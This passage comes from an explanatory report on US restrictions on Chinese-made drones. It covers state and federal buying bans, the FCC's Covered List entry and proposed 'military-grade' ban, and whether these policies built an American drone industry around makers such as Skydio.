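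The sum also leaves out an advantage of waiting. Compliant drones improved quickly after 2023, so a department that bought in 2026 avoided many of the faults that officers described to the Florida Senate. But Arkansas police forces keep flying Chinese drones for four years, and the state accepts the risk that those drones leak sensitive footage during that time. Jason Day, a public safety specialist who writes for the trade site Autonomy Global, argues in *Beyond the Headlines* that a phased change would have spared Florida much of its disruption. He offers no data, and there will be none from Arkansas until its deadline arrives.

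In July 2026 MTAS, a University of Tennessee service that advises towns and cities, published the first statewide survey of public safety drones. Of the 73 agencies that answered, 37 flew drones and 12 more planned to start within two years, so the state's three-year-old purchase ban had not stopped police and fire departments from running or planning drone programmes. There is no earlier survey to compare, so nobody can tell whether more agencies would have flown drones without the ban.

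The Virginia General Assembly's *Local Drone Replacement* (2025) provides $1 million for local police, fire and ambulance services to trade in their drones ahead of possible federal restrictions. North Dakota approved $9 million in May 2025, according to the police news site Police1. At Florida's cap of $25,000 per drone, Virginia's money would replace 40 drones and North Dakota's 360.

Estimates of how bans would affect other states need the same care as Florida's. The most repeated one comes from Missouri, where lawmakers have considered a bill. DroneDJ, which largely follows DJI's own case, writes that the bill would ground nearly 90% of the state's public safety drones. DroneXL writes that a state analysis found 90% of drone *teams* would stop operating. These predictions are very different. If 90% of the drones are Chinese, a bill can ground them all, but most of the teams may then buy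 others, as most of the Florida agencies in the table did or tried to do. Neither site links to a published state document that would show which version is right.

A reported price increase in North Carolina, from $2,600 to over $15,000 a drone, is also doubtful. Both sites attribute the figures to agencies there, but the figures match the averages that GAO calculated for the Interior Department and may be misattributed. DroneXL gives no method for its projection that replacing Chinese drones nationwide would cost $4 billion to $10 billion.

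Estimates from single departments are more useful, because an official has to defend them in a budget. Police in Austin, Texas, estimated that replacing their DJI fleet would cost $120,000, and police in Pearland, near Houston, reported that American models cost three to four times as much as DJI's. Austin's bill is small for a big city's police force, but a village department with one drone may be unable to afford a $20,000 replacement and have no helicopter to call on instead.

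## Did government buying bans create a domestic drone industry?

Government buying bans probably helped Skydio, a California drone maker, a good deal, but on their own they created too few sales to support a domestic industry. Agencies that gave up Chinese drones paid several times more for replacements, and officials hoped this money would build American factories. By 2026 Skydio was the only large American maker of drones for police, utilities and soldiers. Several suppliers of military drones were also growing fast, but most of that growth has other causes. Private buyers, who could choose freely until December 2025, almost all kept flying Chinese drones.

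### How protection is supposed to work

Economists call the case for a protected market the infant-industry argument. A new manufacturer has high costs because it has made few products, and it can't sell enough to lower them while buyers can choose a cheaper rival. If the government keeps the rival out for a time, the newcomer can sell at a high price, learn from each batch and eventually compete without help. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill accepted this argument only when the protection was temporary and the industry could later survive without it. Charles Bastable added that the later savings must exceed what buyers overpaid during the protection.

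The classic evidence for this kind of learning comes from aircraft. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by about 20% every time a factory's total output doubled. If all costs follow that pattern, the *n*th drone costs *n*^−0.32 times as much as the first. Drone costs may fall faster or more slowly than this, so Wright's figure is only a rough guide.

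Suppose a firm has built 5,000 drones. An order for 264 more, the number that four Interior bureaus bought in fiscal 2019, would lower its unit cost by less than 2%. An order for 4,000 would lower it by about 17%. The firm would have to build about 24,000 in all to offset the 65% premium that Interior paid for a compliant fire-lighting drone, and about 1.3 million to offset the nearly sixfold rise in Interior's average price. The sixfold figure compares different kinds of drone, and the established rival's costs would also fall as it built more. Even so, these figures suggest that protection is more likely to work for specialised aircraft than for cheap camera drones.

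Demand must also be steady. A firm that expects its customers to vanish next year won't build a factory or design its own motors.

### How many drones the government bought

Interior was too small a customer to provide that demand. Sacra's *Skydio*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Skydio earned $180 million in 2024. Interior's 2019 purchases, even at 2023 prices, come to only about $4 million, or 2% of that. The 2020 order took a customer away from Chinese makers but brought American makers almost no sales. GAO's purchase records show that the four bureaus bought 23 drones in the three fiscal years after the order, for roughly $350,000.

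State governments were a somewhat larger market. The Oregon Department of Aviation surveyed 25 state transport departments and counted 467 drones that they had grounded or restricted, according to DroneXL (2026). Replacing all of them at $20,000 each would bring manufacturers about $9 million in one-time sales. Oregon's estimate of the national exposure, $50 million to $2 billion, is too wide to be much use. Florida's replacement fund added about $25 million over three years.

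The Pentagon was the obvious large buyer, but it bought few small drones before 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AUVSI, the trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, counted only 4,000 purchases in a year, which its chief executive, Michael Robbins, called a "stunningly low number". AUVSI estimated that Ukraine had bought about two million. At the roughly $17,500 that the Army later paid for each Skydio drone, 4,000 drones would cost about $70 million. The 2026 defence budget set aside roughly ten times as much, $726 million, for small surveillance drones, but Robbins doubted that even this was enough.

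Federal buying was also erratic. The Pentagon halted purchases of commercial drones in 2018, and the General Services Administration did so in 2021. Both halts covered American models as well as Chinese ones, so manufacturers could not have planned production around these agencies' orders.

### From five approved makers to 81 companies

Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of approved drones, grew out of an Army project to choose a reconnaissance drone small enough for a soldier's rucksack. By autumn 2018 the Army had picked designs from five companies. Congress then passed section 848, which banned Chinese drones in the Defense Department, and the companies had to adapt their designs to comply, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *THE SKIES GROW EVEN MORE BLUE FOR DOD UAS*. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, then offered versions of these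 drones to the whole government.

The five makers on the list at its launch that August were Altavian, Parrot, Skydio, Teal and Vantage Robotics (Seapower, 2020). The list excluded Chinese products but did not require American ones, and Parrot is French, so a sale under the ban could support a factory in Europe. The list originated with the Army, which also explains why its drones suited Interior so poorly.

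Makers also struggled to find parts, because suppliers in adversary countries dominated the market for some components. The DIU asked industry for replacements, such as radios, flight computers and cameras, that any drone maker could buy. More than 60% of the first approved drones used something from this effort, and one product, a flight processor from the American firm ModalAI, went on general sale. This was probably the most useful thing the programme did for a young industry, because a component sold to many drone makers can be produced in larger volumes than any one of them needs.

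In March 2021 the DIU asked for commercial drones and received more than 100 responses in 14 days. The table shows how the Blue UAS list has changed since then, using figures from Intelligence Community News, Stickney's *DIU Updates Blue UAS List and Framework With 23 Drones*, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Blue UAS Moves Out of DIU to DCMA, New Portal Launches*.

| Stage | What the list gained or held |
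|---|---|
| August 2020 | Drones from 5 makers |
| 2021 | 11 companies, with 14 drones, chosen for vetting |
| January 2022 | 13 models from 10 of those companies approved |
| Later round, after three days of test flights in California | 23 drones and 14 components selected |
| December 2025 | 81 companies, more than 39 drones and 165 components |

The drones got better as well as more numerous. The January 2022 group included Freefly's heavy-lift Alta X, which Interior later adopted, and mapping drones that fly like small aeroplanes.

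Manufacturers complained mostly that vetting was slow. In December 2025 the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees Pentagon contracts, took over the list, and DIU stayed on as a partner. Robbins told DRONELIFE that DCMA had more money and staff. DCMA wrote on its website that it wanted to replace a "slow certification process" with a marketplace. It was still working on this in July 2026, according to *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026).

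Approval covers one exact configuration. If a maker changes the radio, camera or firmware, the drone loses its cleared status until assessors review the change, according to DroneXL. This rule addresses the risk that an update could make a tested drone insecure, but it also penalises small, young firms that learn by improving their products through frequent releases.

The length of the list is a poor measure of output. If the Pentagon had spread a year's purchases of 4,000 drones evenly over 39 models, it would have bought about 100 of each. A long list gives buyers choice, but a firm lowers its cost per drone by selling thousands of the same model. The Pentagon's 2025 reforms partly address this with a second, shorter list of preferred drones.

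For small makers, the list may matter most outside the Pentagon. Several Justice Department and Homeland Security grant programmes require or favour listed drones, so the list may determine which drones a police department that depends on federal money can afford.

### Skydio leaves the consumer market

Skydio, founded in 2014, first sold drones that could follow and film their owners. In February 2023 it raised $230 million and opened a plant in Hayward, California, which the company said had ten times its previous capacity (DroneXL, 2023). Six months later it stopped selling to consumers. In a blog post, *Skydio to Sunset Consumer Drone Offerings* (Bry, 2023), chief executive Adam Bry called the consumer drone a success but emphasised the work of more than 1,500 business and government customers.

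Skydio left the open market, where it faced DJI's consumer prices, and concentrated on customers who had reasons beyond price to avoid Chinese drones. This was a sensible business decision, and Sacra estimates that the company's revenue rose 80% in 2024, from a little over $100 million. But under the infant-industry argument, a protected firm should get stronger and then compete with its rivals in the open market.

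The closest figure to a production count for an American drone maker is Skydio's own shipment total. By April 2026 it had shipped more than 60,000 drones, according to company figures in DroneXL (2026). That is roughly 7,500 a year since its first sales in 2018. The total includes consumer drones from before 2023, exports and military orders, so it doesn't show how many sales resulted from the bans. Skydio also planned to triple production in 2026.

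Prices have not fallen as the theory predicts. The first approved drones sold for $7,800 to $21,000 in 2021, and Skydio's main model, the X10, cost $16,000 to $25,000 in 2026. Part of the rise reflects a better product. The Interior Department's early compliant drones were prone to crash, but by 2025 it relied mostly on the X10 and had few accidents. This is good evidence that American makers learned to build reliable drones, but there is no comparable evidence that they learned to build them cheaply.

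Skydio's costs may have fallen while its prices did not, but the company has never published a profit margin. DroneXL, which campaigns against the bans, argues that the premium paid by agencies in places like Florida financed Skydio's growth. The infant-industry argument for protection depends on this being true. Whether buyers get lower prices in return will depend partly on competition. *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the police supplier Axon, which was investing $1.2 billion in Skydio, became its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. Police departments that may not buy from DJI now have less room to bargain.

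### What American operators fly

In a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, university researchers placed 166 sensors at 64 locations to pick up Remote ID, a signal that most newer drones use to broadcast their identity and position. DJI made more than 96% of the drones they detected up to November 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Skydio made slightly more than 1%, and all other makers together made less than 2.4%.

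The sensors miss homemade drones and others that do not broadcast. They mostly detect small consumer drones, a market Skydio has left, so Skydio's share among police and utilities must be higher than 1%. The researchers' own summary, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, also warns of data quality problems and variation from place to place.

Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, surveyed 8,056 operators before the government barred new foreign models in December 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported that 96.7% of them used DJI drones and 70% used nothing else. Only 4.9% used Skydio drones, compared with 9.2% for the Chinese maker Autel and 7.9% for custom-built drones. The table shows these figures alongside an older survey of buyers that DRONELIFE covered in 2017.

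| Measure | DJI | Skydio |
|---|---|---|
| Drone purchases in the United States and Canada, 2017 survey | 62% | – |
| Drones detected by sensors, 2025 | Over 96% | Slightly over 1% |
| Operators who use the brand, Pilot Institute | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| Public safety respondents who use the brand, Pilot Institute | 97% | 13% |

If Pilot Institute had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error on Skydio's 4.9% would be about half a percentage point. But people chose whether to answer, and operators who feared losing their drones had more reason to answer. Commercial UAV News reports that 83% of respondents flew commercially and that 43% worked mainly in photography, video or media, but does not say how the company recruited them. Pilot Institute says in *We analyzed all 3,824 comments the FCC received on the drone ban* that it has trained more than 450,000 pilots. If it found respondents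 among its own customers, the sample would lean towards individuals with small drones. A utility with fifty aircraft would also count the same as a wedding photographer with one.

These biases probably inflate DJI's share, though not by enough to change the conclusion. The sensor data have different weaknesses from the survey and support the same conclusion. The two surveys can't show a trend, because one counts purchases and the other counts users, but none of this evidence suggests that American makers had taken much of the general market by 2025. Bry wrote in October 2024 that Chinese companies were "rapidly losing market share" to Skydio and its Western peers. That may have been true of police and military buyers, but not of American operators as a whole.

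The respondents' reasons for staying with DJI are more informative than their forecasts. Among those who had evaluated other brands, 64% cited higher prices, 64% cited worse performance, such as flight time or camera quality, and about 55% cited less reliable hardware. Price was a barrier for 86% of public safety users. About 29% of all respondents said that no other drone met their needs. Nearly 24% predicted that they would close their drone business if they lost access to DJI, but like the Florida operators surveyed in 2022, they were forecasting the effects of a rule that was not yet in force.

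Very few of these buyers had moved to American drones, even though DJI's were already hard to get. In 2024 customs officers began blocking most DJI shipments under a law against imports made with forced labour. About 46% of respondents had noticed higher prices for DJI drones or parts in the previous year, and 42% had been unable to buy a model they wanted.

### The parts that still came from China

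The buying bans also did little to shift the supply of parts away from China. Section 848 covers flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera), ground control systems and software, all of which handle data or control the aircraft. It does not cover motors, magnets or batteries. That makes sense as protection against spying, because a motor can't transmit pictures. But a drone could comply with the law and still need a Chinese part to fly, so the law does almost nothing about the other security problem, the risk that a supplier stops delivering.

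Small drones use brushless motors, which need strong permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals such as neodymium. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of these magnets. It also dominates production of lithium battery cells, which have to be light and release power quickly enough to lift an aircraft. Drone makers can't easily bring this work home because they order so little. If each of the 4,000 drones the Pentagon buys in a year had four motors, they would need 16,000 motors plus spares, spread over many designs. Parts makers have the same infant-industry problem as drone makers, with even smaller orders.

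This dependence hurt Skydio in October 2024, when China sanctioned the company for selling drones to Taiwan's National Fire Agency. Skydio's only battery supplier belonged to the Japanese company TDK, but the factory was in Dongguan, in southern China, and so was subject to Chinese orders. According to DIGITIMES, China's foreign ministry ordered the factory to stop supplying Skydio before the company could arrange another source.

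Bry told customers in *China's Sanctions on Skydio* that each new drone would come with only one battery. He called this a "drastic step", and new suppliers were not due until spring 2025. Skydio extended the software licences and warranties of customers who received fewer batteries than they had ordered. A police unit with one battery has to recharge it after every flight before the drone can fly again, so the shortage made every drone delivered less useful.

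Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war* reports that a US official suggested another motive to the Financial Times, saying Beijing had probably targeted Skydio as a competitor to DJI. Ukraine had recently asked for thousands of Skydio's X10 drones. Either motive supports the supply-chain case for making drones at home. But four years after section 848 took effect, the leading American maker still relied on one factory in China for a part its drones could not fly without.

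Bry wrote that Skydio had invested heavily in moving its supply of other parts out of China and was already looking for other battery makers when the sanctions came. Skydio's later growth suggests that the shortage delayed deliveries more than it drove customers away. The sanctions gave drone makers a much more urgent reason to replace Chinese batteries than the buying rules had given them to replace Chinese radios and cameras.

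### War, Army orders and police programmes

American drone companies grew quickly after 2022, but buying bans explain only part of this growth. AeroVironment, which makes military drones, is the clearest example of growth with a different cause. Its Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then crashes into it. Losey (2025) reported in *AeroVironment eyes new factory, drone launches for Switchblade* that the company was planning another factory because Switchblades had become an important weapon for Ukraine and the U.S. Army planned to use more of them. DJI does not sell such weapons, so banning its drones did not remove a competitor to the Switchblade.

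A company's revenue growth can also overstate growth in the industry. AeroVironment (2025) reported record quarterly revenue of $472.5 million, up 151% in a year. More than half of that revenue came from BlueHalo, which it had acquired and which was one of the eleven firms in the second Blue UAS round. The rest of the business grew 21%. The merger moved existing sales from one American firm to another without adding to national drone output.

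Shield AI, a defence company in San Diego, expected revenue of at least $540 million in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It also grew mainly on military spending. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its Drone Dominance directive of July 2025 pushed military units to buy small drones faster. In March 2026 the Army ordered nearly 3,000 X10D drones, the military version of Skydio's main model, for $52 million. DroneXL calls this the largest purchase of small drones from a single company in American military history. By comparison, the entire Pentagon had recently bought 4,000 drones in a year.

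The Pentagon's ban kept this money from going to China, but the Army would probably have avoided Chinese drones anyway. It had stopped using DJI in 2017, two years before Congress acted, and had already chosen Skydio and the other four for its reconnaissance project. The size of the budget mattered more to makers of military drones than the law did.

Police demand is harder to separate from the bans. Many departments now keep drones in rooftop docks and send one to an emergency call before officers arrive. Skydio analysed 6,000 such flights by 61 agencies and found that the drone arrived first 70% of the time and that 23% of calls needed no patrol car. The company has an obvious interest in these results. But police had found such flights useful before the bans limited who could supply the drones. The sheriff's office in Collier County, Florida, was already sending drones to calls from a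 rooftop when the state grounded its fleet.

| Buyers | Rules on Chinese drones before December 2025 | Other influences | American makers' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and small businesses | Free to buy; customs delays from 2024 | Low prices | Skydio left in 2023 |
| Interior's four main drone bureaus | No purchases after January 2020 | Tight budgets | 23 drones sold in three years, then a recovery |
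| Police and fire departments | Bans in some states and under some grants | Drones sent to emergency calls | Skydio counts over 1,200 agencies |
| Armed forces | No purchases or flights | War in Ukraine, larger budgets | Thousands of drones ordered |

In this comparison, American makers sold in volume only where buyers had both a rule or strong preference against Chinese drones and the money to buy alternatives. The Interior Department had the rule but not the money, and for years it bought almost no drones. Small businesses, which had money but faced no such rule, bought Chinese drones. The comparison is rough because buyers such as soldiers and wedding photographers also differ in other ways. State transport agencies are an exception to the pattern. Skydio says that 45 of 51 use its drones, though far fewer states ban Chinese ones. Federal grant conditions may explain some of those sales,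 and some agencies may prefer a drone that can steer itself around obstacles when inspecting bridges.

### Would American makers have survived without the bans?

The strongest argument that the buying rules helped the industry is that they kept a few firms alive until larger orders arrived. Before the restrictions, a government contract was not enough to keep a drone maker going. 3D Robotics won a Department of the Interior contract in 2016 and stopped making drones soon after. Skydio could not build a lasting business selling to consumers. If every American maker had closed in the early 2020s, the Army would have had no domestic supplier with a working factory when it wanted thousands of drones. Skydio opened its Hayward plant three years before the Army's big order, when its customers were mainly businesses, police and other public agencies.

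A surviving supplier can also be useful in a crisis. During the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021, security forces at Ramstein Air Base in Germany asked for help protecting the base and the refugees there. Skydio sent an engineer and six drone systems, and had the troops trained and flying two days after the request, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

This case is somewhat weaker because private investors paid for most of the early learning. Skydio had raised $562 million by February 2023, far more than Interior or the states could have paid it for drones by then. But investors may have put in that money because they expected the government to keep DJI out of the public market. DroneXL concluded in April 2026 that Skydio's $4.4 billion valuation was based on the assumption that the restrictions would stay. If that is right, the bans helped Skydio much more by raising its expected future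 sales than by producing early ones.

By Mill's standard, the industry has not yet shown that it can stand alone. Exports are a partial test, because American bans do not apply to foreign buyers. Skydio says that 29 allied nations have its drones, and Spain signed a contract worth €18 million. But allied armies have their own reasons to avoid Chinese equipment, so these sales show that Skydio can compete with other Western makers but not that it can match DJI on price. A better test would be whether American police departments that are free to buy from DJI or Skydio with their own money still pick Skydio's X10. Pasco County in Florida ran a drone programme without Chinese aircraft before the state required it, but nobody has published how many others did the same.

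## What changes when new foreign models are barred from the whole market?

The FCC's authorisation ban gradually affects hobbyists, farmers and photographers as well as public agencies. Models that were already approved stay on sale, so in its first year the ban mostly limited which new models people could buy.

### From a security finding to a refused approval

The Covered List is based on a 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. The FCC keeps the list but cannot add to it on its own initiative (FCC, 2026).

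The list affects a maker when it applies for radio approval for a new model. The maker must certify in good faith that it did not produce the device in a foreign country. The FCC does not require any particular proof, but it can act against false certifications.

The list's first entries, in March 2021, named Huawei and four other Chinese makers of telecoms and camera equipment. The drone entry instead depends on where a drone is made, so a Japanese firm can get approval for drones it builds in Ohio, but an American firm needs an exemption for drones it builds in Vietnam. DJI and Autel are worse off than other foreign makers because the 2025 defence act singles out their equipment. The Pentagon's January determination, reproduced in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption* (2026), exempts vetted and mostly American drones but excludes devices that the act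 covers. DJI therefore could not use those exemptions even if it opened an American factory.

The FCC approves drones by model, and the listing stops only new approvals, so owners may keep flying models that are already approved. Dealers may also import more units of a DJI model approved in 2024, and buyers may fly them. Someone who buys an unapproved foreign model overseas generally may not fly it in the United States.

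Approved drones can also still receive software updates, which the ban excludes at least through the end of 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Stopping updates would leave known flaws unrepaired. But supporters of the bans worry most that an update could make a tested drone unsafe, and the ban does little to reduce that risk in drones Americans already own.

The right to keep flying a drone becomes less useful as the drone ages and its manufacturer stops servicing it. DJI set 31 October as the end of service for its Phantom 4 Pro V2 camera drone and 2 November for two crop sprayers, according to DroneXL's *Spray Drone Group Seeks FCC Carve-Out as Westborough Votes to Ban Pads*. Farmers with those sprayers can still buy approved successors, but the FCC's July proposals would stop those purchases.

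### Why the entry barely touches batteries

The entry covers whole drones and their "critical components": flight controllers, radios, ground stations, navigation systems, cameras, batteries, motors and related software. The FCC reads this more narrowly than the wording suggests, counting only components designed mainly for drones. A general-purpose camera that could be mounted on a drone can still get approval.

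The FCC can also refuse approval only to products that need it. It says in its answers that generic batteries probably never needed approval, and that the listing creates no new requirement. The same is presumably true of most simple motors. American makers depend on China most for batteries and motors, so the entry covers the industry's main weakness but gives the FCC little power over it.

The government instead regulates these parts through the exemptions. A company that wants a conditional approval must plan to make all critical components in the United States, including those that need no radio approval. A firm with an exemption therefore faces stricter requirements for its batteries than a firm that never needed an exemption.

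Drones made only for federal use generally need no FCC approval either, so the listing does not affect what the Pentagon buys. Some of the investment that officials credit to the ban may therefore be a response to Pentagon demand.

### Exemptions for named products

Makers whose drones are not exempt as Blue UAS models, drones made mostly in America or toys can ask the defence or homeland security department for a conditional approval. The Pentagon granted the first four in March 2026, and there were 15 by 21 July, according to the FCC (2026) notice that extended the other exemptions. The approved products include a Verity drone that counts stock in warehouses, five models from Ceres Air and a drone from Flock Safety, which supplies police forces.

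Several of the 15 companies are American. Flock presumably needed an exemption because too much of its drone comes from abroad to count as domestic. The rule was meant to help American makers, but it also requires some of them to ask the Pentagon for permission to sell.

The first approvals would have ended on 31 December 2026. In July the Pentagon removed the end date for makers that keep to their onshoring plans and whose products pass updated vetting. It will take new applications until 1 January 2028. By comparison, approvals for foreign internet routers, which joined the Covered List in March, last about 18 months.

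An open-ended approval gives a company time to build a factory and recover the cost. It also removes officials' deadline for deciding whether the company has done what it promised. The public list gives product names and starting dates but no milestones, so outsiders cannot tell from it which plans are on schedule.

### Plans to stop sales of approved models

In October 2025, two months before it listed drones, the FCC adopted a procedure for stopping the import and sale of an approved product without revoking its approval, so owners may keep using it. The FCC first used the procedure on 26 June 2026, against older equipment from Huawei and the other four companies on the original list. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the FCC could use the same procedure against every approved DJI drone still on sale.

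On 17 July the FCC proposed to use it against nine drone companies. The notice, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), cites press reports that eight of them sell copies of equipment from the makers singled out in the 2025 act. All eight failed to answer the FCC's questions properly. One, Xtra, allegedly copied software code as well as hardware.

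The ninth company, XAG, which makes farm drones in Dongguan, in southern China, did reply, but it asked for 60 more days on two questions. Chinese export controls might cover the answers, and XAG wanted to ask China's commerce ministry whether it was allowed to respond. The FCC answered in its notice that American law has no exception for a foreign government's objections. This is unusually concrete public evidence that Chinese law can interfere with a drone maker's response to an American regulator. But the questions were about the company, and the episode doesn't show that anyone took customers' flight data.

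On 10 August the FCC (2026) proposed the same treatment for Anzu Robotics, an American company that has its drones built in Malaysia. Anzu had answered the FCC's questions confidentially, but public reports suggest that it licenses its technology from a company the 2025 act singles out. The broad entry has the advantage that the FCC doesn't have to prove a link to DJI, because any drone made in Malaysia is foreign. A ban on named companies is easier to evade, since a maker can sell the same drone under a new name.

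The FCC has also begun a case that could revoke existing approvals. On 21 July it ordered Odyssey Robot to show why it should not lose two of its approvals, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans*. The FCC describes this as its first revocation proceeding against a drone company trying to evade its rules. Revocation could also affect owners, because the FCC's assurance that they may keep flying depends on the approval remaining valid.

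### What the FCC calls "military-grade"

The broadest proposal, also from 21 July, would ban the import and sale of foreign drones with any one of seven features, regardless of manufacturer. The table lists each feature with the reason given in the FCC (2026) notice and a common civilian use.

| Feature | FCC's concern | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight of 55 pounds or more | Can carry weapons or heavy sensors a long way | Lifting cargo, treating large fields |
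| Ability to spray pesticide | Could spread chemical or biological agents | Crop spraying, mosquito control |
| Thermal camera | Finds people and equipment at night or under camouflage | Search and rescue, firefighting |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser | Maps terrain through foliage | Surveying |
| Docking station | Allows flights around the clock without a crew | Police drones that answer emergency calls |
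| Special design to incorporate a defence article | Allows cheap precision strikes | Little or none |
| Swarming | Can overwhelm air defences | Light shows |

The ban would start 180 days after the FCC published a final rule in the Federal Register. It would not cover drones for federal use, products with an exemption from the Covered List, or drones that people have already bought.

The FCC tentatively concluded that the economic effects would be minor because most individual drone operators fly for recreation and seldom need these features, and because American production is more common among advanced drones than among cheap ones. Even if both points are true, they don't show that the effects would be minor. The ban would affect a small share of drones but a large share of paid and emergency work, since rescue teams, for example, often need thermal cameras. Nearly all the public safety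 respondents in Pilot Institute's earlier survey flew DJI drones, so most such teams would probably have to change supplier for their next thermal drone.

DJI called the July plans a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. DJI has a point about sales. In December the FCC (2025) said the listing applied on a "going forward basis", and in January it told the public that approved drones could in general still be imported, sold and used. The July proposals would leave only use unaffected. But the FCC had adopted the procedure for ending sales before it listed drones, so DJI and its dealers had reason to expect that the FCC might use it.

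### Who objected, and who did not

Pilot Institute read and coded each comment that the FCC received on the military-grade plan. DroneXL (2026) reports that of the 3,824 with readable text, 3,770 opposed the plan as written and 16 supported it. More than a quarter of the filings arrived in the last three days, after the FCC refused to extend the deadline.

About three-quarters of respondents rejected the ban outright, and another 20% or so supported its security aims but objected to its scope, according to Commercial UAV News. These responses don't measure public opinion, because people who stand to lose their equipment have the most reason to write, and Pilot Institute makes its money from drone pilots.

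Even the plan's likely supporters wanted changes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tough policies towards China, urged the FCC to stop imports and sales of military-grade drones, arguing that the advanced models come mostly from foreign adversaries and could be used for spying or sabotage. But FDD (2026) also asked for a clearer definition and accepted that not every heavy-lift drone is a threat. Skydio, which would gain most from losing DJI as a competitor, did not fully endorse the plan, according to TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'*. An industry group for spray drones asked for an exemption.

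DJI argued in its filing that no security agency had ever endorsed the seven categories, according to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Ban Comments Counted* (2026). The FCC says it based them on other agencies' rules and on discussions with national security agencies, which is weaker than an endorsement. In its notice, the FCC relies mainly on the December determination that all foreign drones pose an unacceptable risk, and argues that this necessarily includes military-grade drones. That follows, but it is no reason to think that a drone with a thermal camera is more dangerous than one without. The FCC offers its own explanations of why it would be, and asked the public whether the risk from these drones is "particularly acute".

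The FCC's explanations are about what a drone can do, but the rule depends on where it was made. An American-made sprayer can spread poison as well as a Chinese one, and so can the foreign sprayers that farmers already own. The case for treating foreign drones differently has to rest on remote access, data or supply, the risks named in the December determination. A thermal camera adds to the data risk mainly where there is something secret to film.

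Rescue teams made the most specific complaint about safety. Kyle Nordfors, who has argued their case in The Hill, says that drones saved 25 to 30 lives and cut searches from 4.5 hours to less than one, and that no American model matches the drones in use. DroneXL summarises these claims but does not explain how the figures were calculated. A thermal camera could plausibly save that much time over searching on foot, but the figures compare having a drone with having none. The ban would do less harm than they suggest wherever a team could afford an American drone.

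In *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, the professional drone pilot David Timm (2026) objects to the method itself, comparing the seven features to the lists lawmakers have used to define assault weapons. The comparison fits in one respect, since a single feature is enough to put a small camera drone in the same class as a strike drone. Timm also suggests that the rule might retroactively bar the use of some features, but according to the FCC's notice, it would not affect the use of drones people already own.

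The military-grade plan was still a proposal when Timm wrote on 1 December 2026. Comments closed on 31 August for the nine-company plan and on 2 September for the military-grade plan, according to the law firm Akin (2026). The June order against Huawei and the others came 91 days after the FCC proposed it. At that pace, a decision on drones would have come in October. Even if the FCC published a final military-grade rule in the first week of December, sales could continue until June 2027.

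### DJI's lawsuit and its claimed losses

DJI sued in February 2026 to overturn the FCC's decision, according to ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). The company has also asked the FCC to reconsider, and the Pentagon filed its opposition on 6 April. The entry was still on the FCC's list when the agency republished it on 21 July.

The government can defend DJI's listing under both the December determination and the 2025 act, so DJI's equipment would probably stay on the list even if a court rejected the determination. Makers in Japan or France would gain more from such a ruling, because only the determination covers them.

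DJI puts its losses at 25 product launches and about $1.56 billion. It has an incentive to estimate high because it wants a court to intervene. The figure also measures the harm to DJI, not the loss to the United States. An American who would have bought a new DJI model loses only the difference between that drone and the best one still on sale. That difference may be small while last year's DJI models remain in the shops. It would grow each year as newer models went on sale abroad, and it would jump if the FCC stopped sales of the old ones.

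### Prices and trade measures

For the same reason, the listing by itself probably did not raise prices much in 2026. Other causes could have, including the customs blocks on DJI shipments that began in 2024. The available price reports compare products at a single point in time. NPR found an American-made rival at twice the price of DJI's Matrice 400, a large professional drone. That ratio is at the bottom of NOAA's earlier range for compliant drones. DroneXL reported that the equipment for one sheriff's drone in Ocean County, New Jersey, cost $29,428. These figures indicate what buyers would pay if they had to switch, but not whether prices have risen since December 2025.

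Tariffs could raise prices sooner than the listing, because they also apply to approved models that the listing leaves on sale. In January 2026 the Commerce Department was investigating drone imports under section 232, a trade law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The FCC describes the Covered List as independent of that process. Unless allies get lower rates, a tariff would also raise the price of European and Japanese drones, including conditionally approved models still built abroad. With a tariff, buyers could still get the drone they want by paying more, which they cannot do once the FCC refuses approval.

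### How much new investment did the ban bring?

The FCC credits the listing with a wave of investment. In its July notice, it says that American producers have since raised billions of dollars and created thousands of manufacturing jobs, and that companies have committed billions more. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has put new investment at $5 billion. DroneXL checked the agency's footnotes and found that they mix funding rounds, a company valuation and five-year pledges. These should not be added together, because a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, and none of that money has to go into a factory.

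| What the FCC cites | Date in 2026 | What it is | Connection with the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline, $600 million | January | Money raised | Announced a month after the listing |
| Zipline, $7.6 billion | January | Valuation | Not money for production |
| Anduril's combat drone plant | March | Production about to start | Federal sales need no FCC approval |
| Skydio, $3.5 billion | April | Pledge | Sells to police and companies that could otherwise buy DJI |
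| Drone factory in Denton, Texas | April | $870,000 city incentive | Unclear |
| PDW, over $110 million | May | Money raised | Mainly military drones |
| Flytrex's American factory | May | Plan to open | Delivery drones, which need FCC approval |
| Quantum Cyber | June | Letter of intent to acquire a factory | Unclear |

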